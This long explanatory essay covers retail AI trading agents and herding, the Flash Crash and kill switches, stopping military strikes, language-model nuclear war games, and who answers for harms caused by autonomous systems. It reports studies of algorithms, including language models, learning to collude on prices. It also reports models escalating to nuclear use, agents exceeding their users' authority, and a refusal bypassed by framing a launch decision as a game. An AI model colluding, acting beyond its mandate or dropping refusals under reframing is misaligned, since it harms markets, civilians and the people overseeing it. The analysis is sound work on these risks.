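Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 10 percent chance of selling a stock on any given day. If they decide independently, about 1,000 sell each day, and the number almost never exceeds 1,100. If they all run the same model on the same news and reach the same decision, all 10,000 sell on about one day in ten, and none sell on the other days. The average number of sellers per day is the same, but a market can absorb steady selling much more easily than selling that comes all at once.

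The agents do not need to be identical for this to matter. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the daily number of sellers typically varies, is

√( *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*) )

where *N* is the number of agents, *p* is each one's chance of selling and *r* is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. With no correlation, the result is 30 sellers. With a correlation of just 0.1, it is about 950.

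Such a correlation could have several causes. Many agents may run on the same model. Claude was named in nine of the ten launches that Chmiel describes, although its share of agents could be lower, since ChatGPT was named in five and customers can often choose. Agents also read much of the same public data. *eToro launches AI app Tori in major investing redesign* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that eToro users can copy an agent that someone else has built. Copies will tend to make the same trades by design.

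Selling by some agents could also trigger selling by others. In an example from eToro, a customer's agent moves into defensive investments when the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, rises above 25, and buys shares again when it falls below 20. If thousands of agents sold shares at 25, their selling could push the index to 26 and set off agents with a slightly higher threshold. The same problem can arise without a language model. In August 2007, a number of professional funds that traded by computer rushed to sell at once and suffered deep losses.

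Agents that share a model may still make different trades, because their customers have different goals, tax positions and holdings, and because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The agents also control little money so far. If Robinhood's 150,000 accounts held an average of $5,000 (an assumed figure) and half of them sold a tenth of their holdings at once, the sales would total $37.5 million, compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars traded on the American stock market each day.

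The danger is greater for a single small company whose shares normally trade $5 million a day. The tendency to pick companies in the news offers some protection, because these are usually large and their shares easy to sell. An instruction to find "little-known tickers", like the one on Robinhood's help page, increases the danger. The amounts agents trade may also grow quickly. Neil McDonald, Moomoo's American chief executive, estimates that agents could account for about 20 percent of the broker's trading volume by the end of 2026, though he has a commercial interest in promoting them.

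### Whether trading programs can learn to collude

Algorithms can learn to keep prices high without being told to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. After many thousands of rounds, two competing programs typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The programs' share of the cartel's extra profit fell from an average of 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

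Language models seem to need much less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran a similar pricing game with GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). The models set prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. A customer or firm could therefore encourage collusion without meaning to, for example by stressing long-term profit.

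In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated learning programs that traded on private information about an asset's value. A trader who buys heavily on such information pushes up the price and reveals the information, so traders earn more as a group if they all hold back. The programs learned to hold back in two ways. Sometimes they punished a rival that traded too aggressively. In noisier markets, a program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck stopped making such trades, even though they would have paid off on average. The second way involves no strategy and happens because the programs share the same flaw in how they learn.

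These results matter more for professional trading than for the new retail products. A customer with $5,000 gains nothing by holding back, because the account is too small to move the price of most stocks. The simulations are closer to a market where a few market makers set the spread in a stock. But the simulated markets had very few traders and stable rules, while real firms face new competitors and change their software often. Joseph Hall nonetheless sees a legal problem when systems coordinate without any agreement between their owners, since there may be no conspiracy to prosecute.

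### The case for giving everyone an agent

eToro argues that automated strategies used to belong to hedge funds and institutions with specialist teams and million-dollar budgets. Moomoo makes a similar point about programming, which plain-English instructions make unnecessary. Some customers are enthusiastic. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor, told the Journal that an agent trading options had turned $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months, and another trader valued it for having no emotions.

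Using a hedge fund's tools does not guarantee a hedge fund's returns. Ahrens's gain is one result over a short period, and it included a trade that returned more than 500 percent, which suggests that the strategy could also lose money very quickly. The Next Web's *Scalable Capital connects €60bn of client assets to outside AI assistants* reports that even Scalable does not yet know whether the connection improves its customers' returns. There may be a better argument for using agents for chores, such as rebalancing a retirement portfolio twice a year or pointing out that a customer has put half of it into one industry. This could help people who would otherwise do nothing. Those tasks need few trades, so the customer could easily approve each one.

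Institutional traders are more skeptical, although their industry automated long before retail investors did. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that these traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The algorithms they use now carry out a strategy within tight limits, whereas an agent would also choose the strategy. A pension fund also has more to lose from one bad decision than a customer who has set aside $200. Still, the traders have a personal stake in their forecast, and retail agents went from almost none to ten launches in half a year.

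### What regulators have done so far

According to Chmiel, no regulator had written rules specifically for AI agents in retail accounts by June 2026. FINRA applies its existing rules whatever the technology. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may go beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that their reasoning can be hard to trace afterward. Ruppert's later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists trade execution among the uses that brokers are beginning to explore, but says it creates no new requirements.

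These warnings mainly concern agents that brokers use themselves. A Robinhood customer, however, connects an outside agent, which Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit. FINRA can examine the broker but does not supervise the company that made the model or the customer who wrote the instruction.

Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of Congress wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about this problem on 23 June, asking for the agency's views on agents that trade for retail customers. The letter contains 13 questions, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). The lawmakers worry that brokers could avoid normal investor protections by calling agents third-party tools, and that agents trained on similar data could all make the same trades. They also urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which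 it withdrew in 2025. Atkins had until 31 July to respond, but no reply seems to be public.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, may act first. Its chairman, Michael Selig, has indicated that it may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice, according to Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. Selig does not want to stifle innovation but thinks these algorithms will need guardrails. CFTC rules would not cover an agent that buys only ordinary shares, because the SEC regulates those.

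Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England has warned about collusion and volatility, which concern the market as a whole more than individual customers. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the Deep?*, he called for firms to test advanced trading algorithms together in simulated markets and to constrain them with closely monitored risk limits. Testing algorithms together would check for herding more directly than testing each one alone, but it would be hard to do with retail agents because every customer writes a different mandate and can change it at any time.

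European supervisors have focused on the lack of protection for people who rely on public AI tools. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* reports that Sweden's financial regulator and ESMA warned in March 2025 that such tools have no duty to act in a customer's best interest and that nobody supervises them. The Swedish regulator is not responsible for agents that private individuals build. Existing rules still slow some trades. Scalable Capital, for example, must provide cost information or a key information document before every securities transaction, and requires explicit confirmation of it.

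Swedish investors can also get automated trading from a licensed firm, which must assess whether the service suits them and handle their complaints. In August, the Swedish broker Avanza introduced such a service, in which an algorithm picks individual stocks. Avanza charges 0.55 to 0.85 percent a year and requires at least one million kronor, roughly $100,000. Savers with less can use a cheaper robo-adviser that buys funds, or build their own agent without the suitability assessment and complaint handling.

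## Stopping a decision and undoing it

Preset limits and human approval can catch a wrong decision before it takes effect. When they miss one, the damage depends on how long the system keeps acting and how much of the result people can reverse. The same rough formula works for trades and for strikes:

harm before a halt = *actions per minute* × *minutes to notice, decide and stop* × *harm per action* × *share that cannot be reversed*

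Knight Capital's faulty router made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes in August 2012. The firm lost $460 million, or $115 per trade and about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

Knight took much longer to decide to stop the router than to notice the problem, because its engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected. According to the SEC, Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, which tripped when losses passed a limit, but the router had no similar safeguard.

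For comparison, imagine an air force that carries out 1,000 strikes a day, with a data fault in 1 percent of its targets that staff take six hours to find:

| | Knight Capital | Air campaign (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 89,000 trades | 0.7 strikes |
| Minutes until the halt | 45 | 360 |
| Harm per action | $115 on average | A 1 percent chance of hitting a wrong target |
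| Share that cannot be reversed | All (the $115 is what Knight finally lost) | All |
| Total | $460 million | 2 or 3 wrong strikes |

Knight's router acted more than 100,000 times as fast as the air force, but two or three bombed homes or schools would be a worse outcome than Knight's. Six hours may be optimistic, since the wrong record behind the strike on the school in Minab had gone uncorrected for years. If the air force carried out half of the day's strikes in the first six hours, as it might in a surprise attack, about five strikes would hit the wrong targets.

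The formula treats every action as equally harmful. But in a market, one program's selling can lower prices and trigger more selling by other programs, so the damage may be far greater in the tenth minute than in the first.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known example is the Flash Crash, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written with staff of the CFTC, the derivatives regulator. Markets were already nervous because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so selling it protects an investor who owns shares against a fall. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed of Kansas,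 according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

The company had made a sale of this size before, using manual orders and several algorithms, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time it used a single algorithm, which was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes.

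High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand at once, so at 2:41 they began to sell them. Soon they were mostly passing the same contracts to each other. In 14 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

This activity raised the trading volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9 percent of the volume sells 1,800. If traders pass the same contracts around until the volume doubles, the program sells 3,600, even though nobody new wants to buy.

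The E-Mini fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. By then, offers to buy it had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then stopped falling. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, it rose from 1,056.75 to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of almost 4 percent.

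The fund's program was still running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts while prices fell and sold the other 40,000 by 2:51 while they rose, so the amount of selling can't explain the crash by itself. The shortage of buyers mattered at least as much, and the pause gave buyers a moment to return.

*The Flash Crash*, which analyzes detailed E-Mini trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three previous days. This is compatible with the official account, since programs that are harmless on a normal day can be dangerous in combination. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that day without intending them to be filled. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

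### When every firm pauses by itself

Individual shares collapsed slightly later, for almost the opposite reason. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move, so that staff could check what was happening. When these pauses began at about 2:45, many offers to buy disappeared. Some firms switched to manual trading but could handle only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

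Customers' orders to sell at the market price could then be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers posted because they had to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. But more than 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10 percent of their earlier price.

A market-wide pause stops buyers and sellers together, but a market maker that pauses by itself withdraws its offer to buy while others can keep selling. Each firm's pause was prudent, but together the pauses made the crash worse.

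### Circuit breakers, price bands and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move beyond a set limit. FINRA told the Senate banking committee that the first version for single shares would stop trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. The weakness was that the bad trade had to happen before the pause began. Exchanges have since replaced this version with price bands, which block trades outside a moving range.

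The main American thresholds are:

| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent below the previous close before 3:25 p.m. | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20 percent | Trading stops for the rest of the day |
| Price band for large companies' shares above $3 | 5 percent from the average price of the past five minutes | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays stuck at its edge for 15 seconds |
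| Price band for most other shares above $3 | 10 percent from the same average | The same |

These pauses work best when prices fall for no good reason. On 16 March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, the S&P 500 fell by 7 percent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Because the bad news was real, the index still ended the day down 12 percent.

Circuit breakers also react only to prices. A faulty program that loses a little on each of a thousand shares may never trip one, so firms need kill switches as well. In Europe, RTS 6 requires trading firms to be able to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange.

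A kill switch leaves the firm with whatever its program has already bought or sold, which can be riskier if the halt comes between two trades meant to offset each other. For example, a firm that has bought futures but not yet sold the matching shares is left holding only the futures, with no protection if their price falls.

Someone also has to be willing to press the switch. Halting a healthy system costs a broker some business and annoys customers, so engineers prefer to look for the fault first. For Knight, the lost business would have been small compared with losing $10 million a minute. A rule written in advance, such as "disconnect if we can't explain a position of $50 million within one minute", would have saved the staff from weighing this up while the losses grew.

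### What cancelling a trade leaves behind

After the market closed on 6 May, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. They voided any trade priced at least 60 percent away from the price at 2:40, a cutoff that the SEC says exchange officials worked out as the markets closed. If a share traded at $40 at 2:40, a later sale at $16 was cancelled but one at $17 stood. Many of the cancelled trades came from retail customers, including some with stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a share falls below a certain price.

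Cancellation can also hurt the person on the other side of the trade. A firm might buy that $40 share for $12 and resell it for $20 a minute later. If the exchange cancels the purchase but lets the sale stand, the firm has to buy a replacement share for $40 to deliver, so it loses $20 instead of earning $8. Firms told the regulators that they considered this risk, among other things, when deciding whether to keep trading that afternoon. So the prospect of cancellations may have driven away some of the buyers who could have prevented the absurd prices.

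Publishing the cutoffs in advance reduces this problem. During normal hours, the price bands now block most trades that an exchange would once have had to cancel. Before and after hours, an exchange can generally cancel a trade if its price differs from the reference price by more than 20 percent for shares worth up to $25, 10 percent for shares worth up to $50, and 6 percent for shares worth more. Such rules protect against bad prices, but most of Knight's trades were at prices not far enough off to qualify, so exchanges cancelled its trades in only six of the 154 stocks.

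Exchanges cannot undo every loss. An investor who panicked and sold a second, unaffected holding has no claim, because that trade took place at a fair price. On most cryptocurrency networks nobody can reverse a settled transfer, so when the agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens, only the stranger who received them could have returned them. A customer who disconnects a trading agent still owns everything it has bought, and orders it has already placed may go through unless the customer cancels them.

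### Calling off an attack

A commander can cancel an air strike before launch at little cost. After launch, the chance of stopping it depends on the weapon:

| Weapon | Who can stop it after launch |
|---|---|
| Artillery shell or unguided bomb | Nobody |
| Laser-guided bomb | The person aiming the laser, who can steer the bomb toward empty ground until shortly before impact |
| Cruise missile with a data link | Its controllers, by sending it to another target |
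| Drone with a working radio link | The pilot |
| Drone with no link | Nobody, though preset limits on time and area may end the mission |
| Nuclear ballistic missile | Nobody |

Some of these weapons leave a fair amount of time after launch. A Tomahawk missile flies at roughly 880 kilometers an hour, so one fired from 800 kilometers away takes almost an hour to arrive, longer than Knight's whole accident. That time helps only if someone discovers the mistake during the flight and can reach the missile's controllers. An hour is unlikely to make a difference if the mistake is in an old database record.

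The Department of Defense requires its autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area their operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or get operator input before continuing. A drone that has lost its link to jamming can't get that input, so it would have to break off by itself. The department also requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions off.

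Limits on area and time can stop a weapon that strays or stays active too long, but they can't stop a weapon from attacking the wrong truck within those limits. To prevent that, someone has to be watching, or the software has to detect its own mistake.

Stopping a weapon can also be dangerous. A drone that aborts its attack still comes down somewhere with its explosives on board. An enemy who learned to forge the stop command could halt a whole attack, so engineers have to protect that command as carefully as the launch command. If a crew switches off an air defense system because the system misidentified one aircraft, they may have no defense against the missiles behind that aircraft.

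A ceasefire is the nearest thing in war to a circuit breaker. An exchange can stop all traders at once because every buy and sell order passes through its computers. Opposing armies share no such system, so their leaders have to agree to stop, and the order has to reach every unit. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not arrived. Radio has made this much less likely, but a drone flying without a communications link can't receive an order to stop.

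### What remains after impact

An investigation after a wrong strike can at least prevent the next one. In the invented air campaign above, staff find the data fault after 250 strikes, when the day's list still has 750 targets, including seven or eight wrong ones. The air force could pause strikes on all 750 until it checks them, or keep attacking while it checks. Pausing may let real missile launchers escape, but continuing at the same rate means another wrong strike about every two and a half hours.

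Money can make up for most of a trading loss because the loss is financial. Payments for deaths can't reverse the harm, and they can take years. The US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

### Whether opposing systems could run away

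People often compare the Flash Crash to what they fear could happen in war if two forces automate their responses. The systems could react to each other and turn a small incident into a large battle before any leader understands what is happening.

Whether an exchange of attacks escalates depends on how strongly each system responds. If each response is 20 percent stronger than the attack it answers, the tenth is about 6 times as strong as the original attack and the twentieth about 38 times. If each is 20 percent weaker, the tenth is about a tenth as strong as the original, and the fighting dies out. Speed determines whether people can step in. With five minutes between responses, the first 20 take an hour and 40 minutes. If people spent six hours considering each response, the same 20 would take five days.

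On this reasoning, systems that only shoot down incoming missiles are a fairly small risk, because destroying a missile harms nobody on the other side. Automated retaliation is much more dangerous. Markets recovered from the Flash Crash partly because an exchange could pause trading for everyone and partly because people could cancel trades, but in a war nobody can pause every side or undo a strike.

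Governments may have a reason not to build a way to stop an automated decision. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a survey-based study by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. An enemy may gamble that a leader who can call off retaliation will do so.

No public case shows two military systems escalating a conflict this way. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, and the recent ones test language models.

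### Language models in nuclear war games

Language models are more likely to influence a nuclear decision as advisers than to make it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions.

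In an earlier war game, summarized by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

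At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. At least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind that destroys cities, in 76 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

The models' reactions to each other are more relevant to runaway escalation. After one side made a nuclear move, which could be anything from an alert to a launch, the other reduced its own level of escalation only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit, so testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look much safer than it was.

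Some of the escalation in these results came from random accidents, which the game added to imitate the confusion of war. Each accident pushed an action one to three steps higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals count the 46 accidents as the models' own behavior. Payne acknowledges that both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had escalated a lesser choice by the model. But accidents affected only about 7 percent of all moves, and they can't explain why no model ever chose to concede.

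The scoring is probably a more serious problem. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. A model that conceded would usually have lost territory, so the rules rewarded much of the aggression that the study found. Real leaders also sometimes gain from pressure, but they have to live with the consequences in their own country.

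Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They don't find the escalation surprising, because models learn from published texts on nuclear strategy, which discuss threats and resolve at length but say little about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise finds that abstract contests between models offer limited insight into real escalation, and favors concrete scenarios informed by exercises with human players.

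These are good reasons not to use the games to predict a war between people. They are less reassuring about using models as advisers, because a model that has learned from lopsided texts will give a general lopsided advice.

A larger study found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, asking each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers. Threats were more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

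The gap between 2 percent and 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is per answer and the second is per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions between the two players. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, the different models, or opponents provoking each other, which can't happen when a model answers a single question.

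Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). That gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have been calmer or more consistent.

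The language and framing of a question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a game in which only one country had nuclear weapons, so launching them won outright. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Such refusals would be a weak safeguard in a real headquarters, where staff run exercises all the time and could easily describe a real crisis to the model as an exercise.

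## Who answers for the outcome

When nobody stops a wrong strike or trade in time, someone may still have to answer for it. A government or firm may have to pay, a court may punish a person, or an official may have to explain the decision in public. Some philosophers argue that when machines make the decisions, there may be nobody who deserves the blame for a harm, which they call a responsibility gap.

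### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from two widely accepted conditions for blame, that a person knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. With ordinary machines, these conditions usually identify who is to blame. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A manufacturer transfers control to the user through an operating manual that describes how the machine will behave.

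A manufacturer cannot specify in a manual everything a machine will do if it keeps learning. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Careful programming would not have prevented it either, because an elevator that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with harms for which it cannot fairly blame anyone.

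The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who it knows have surrendered. His argument has five steps:

1. A war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers do not bear it if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict.
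3. The commander does not bear it, because the orders influenced the weapon's choice but did not determine it.
4. The machine does not bear it, because punishment requires suffering and a machine cannot suffer in the right way.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to bear the blame. A commander could agree to take the blame anyway, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the commander.

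Sparrow's imagined aircraft is far more capable than current weapons. He accepts that a weapon that merely hits the wrong thing sometimes is like artillery, and that the officer who orders its use remains responsible. A Patriot battery, or a drone with a list of shapes to look for, is much closer to artillery. Matthias's argument is also strongest for systems that keep learning in use, such as a trading model that retrains every night. If developers stop training a model before deployment, they can at least measure how often it is wrong.

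### Answering for a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but denies that commanders lack control. On his definition, people control an outcome if some order of theirs would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region controls whether people there face the risk of a wrong attack, but not whether the drone bombs a particular truck, since it might have picked another in a slightly different situation.

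Himmelreich compares this to a killer who puts two captives in a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which one dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Commanders, unlike the killer, may have good intentions, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue chief who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. Himmelreich considers the chief answerable for the decision, which means having to explain it and perhaps apologize, but blameworthy only if it was reckless or negligent.

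This reply is convincing for most systems now in use. Officers who worked with Lavender said they knew it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. A commander who approves 1,000 names from its list should expect about 100 of them to be wrong, and not knowing which 100 is no excuse. Matthias objects that statistics about a machine do not guarantee against its errors and so do not settle who is responsible. They may not settle who is to blame for a particular error, but whoever chose to use the system still has to justify accepting a known error rate.

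The reply holds only if the commander had a real choice and honest information. If a contractor reported that its software mistakes 1 civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one, when its own tests had found 1 in 10, most of the blame would move to the contractor. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide and must take responsibility for AI recommendations that the commander neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. That commander has little real control over each decision, so the person who chose to fight with that system at that pace bears more responsibility. Schulzke likewise replies to Sparrow, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, that the chain of command distributes responsibility among several people.

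Responsibility gaps also arise without AI. Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician who, through nobody's fault, loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recalls that the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and paid the victims and their families $4.5 million. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody stood trial. The Pentagon punished no one for the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021.

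Sparrow would answer that accidents happen in every war, and that he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. The disagreement is therefore partly about frequency, since AI could make an occasional responsibility gap routine even if it doesn't create a new kind.

Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of this debate repeats older philosophical disputes, especially about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. John Danaher, whom Himmelreich cites, describes a "retribution gap" in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but cannot find one. A bereaved family may get little comfort from hearing that a commander took a reasonable risk. The wish to punish someone can also lead people to blame whoever was closest to the machine.

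### The operator as crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room's readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but their instruments were misleading, and managers had cut corners on valve testing and kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

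Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly at fault, but an operator who deserves some blame can still receive more than a fair share. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

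An officer who approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds risks the same treatment. The approval is in the officer's name, but other people set the threshold, the pace and the number of civilian deaths allowed. A Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. The official is right about the software, and the chain of command includes senior officers. But an operator's click is much easier to prove than a general's failure to keep a database up to date, and the statement leaves out the companies that supply the software.

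### What a prosecutor has to prove

An attack can break international humanitarian law without anyone committing a crime. According to Just Security, a strike on a school violates the duty to attack only military targets, and failing to do everything feasible to check the target violates a separate duty. But under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, attacking a civilian building is a war crime only if the attacker intended to hit a civilian building. An officer who sincerely believed that the school in Minab was a naval building does not meet that test, however careless the mistake.

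In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) suggest asking whether relying on faulty AI intelligence was a reasonable mistake. That test would be stricter than the Rome Statute, under which even an unreasonable mistake can be a defense if it means the person lacked the required intent.

The UN mission that investigated Minab considered the attack reckless, a harsher conclusion than Just Security's. The two disagree partly about the facts, since Just Security relied on the early findings of the American inquiry. The law is also unsettled. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians can be a war crime, whereas the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who ignored clear warning signs might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the Rome Statute. Neither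 the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so no international court is likely to decide the matter.

Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. A prosecutor would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. Under American doctrine, targeting officers are supposed to review all available intelligence instead of simply accepting an old database label, which may establish the duty. But the offense applies only to service members, and the prosecutor has to attribute the failure to a particular person. At Minab, the candidates include the people who should have corrected the database, those who entered the site into Maven, and everyone who later reviewed it.

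The researcher Vincent Boulanin, cited in Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026), says that the law still applies when AI is involved, but is harder to use when programmers, commanders, analysts, procurement officials and companies have each contributed.

### Why commanders are hard to convict

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known about crimes by forces under their effective control and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes. Scharf and Bazzy stress that "should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than intent. Just Security describes a stricter test, in which the commander must have known about the crime or consciously disregarded clear information. The Rome Statute applies the stricter test to civilian superiors, such as a defense minister, and the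 "should have known" test to military commanders.

Even under the easier test, a commander is responsible only if a subordinate committed a crime. If everyone involved in the Minab strike made an honest mistake, there may be no crime that a commander failed to prevent.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to make sure the software was properly designed and tested, monitor it, and step in when it went wrong. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers and procurement officers as commanders of a kind. These duties are sensible, but they do not solve the legal problem. Software has no intent, so it cannot commit the crime that the doctrine of command responsibility requires. And a developer who wrote code two years before a strike usually cannot stop the strike or punish anyone for it, so it is hard to see how the developer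 had effective control.

They also propose treating people as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. This would apply to a commander who hears that a quarter of the names on a list are wrong and lowers the threshold anyway. Courts would have to decide how much extra risk is criminal, because using any imperfect system makes some unlawful results more likely.

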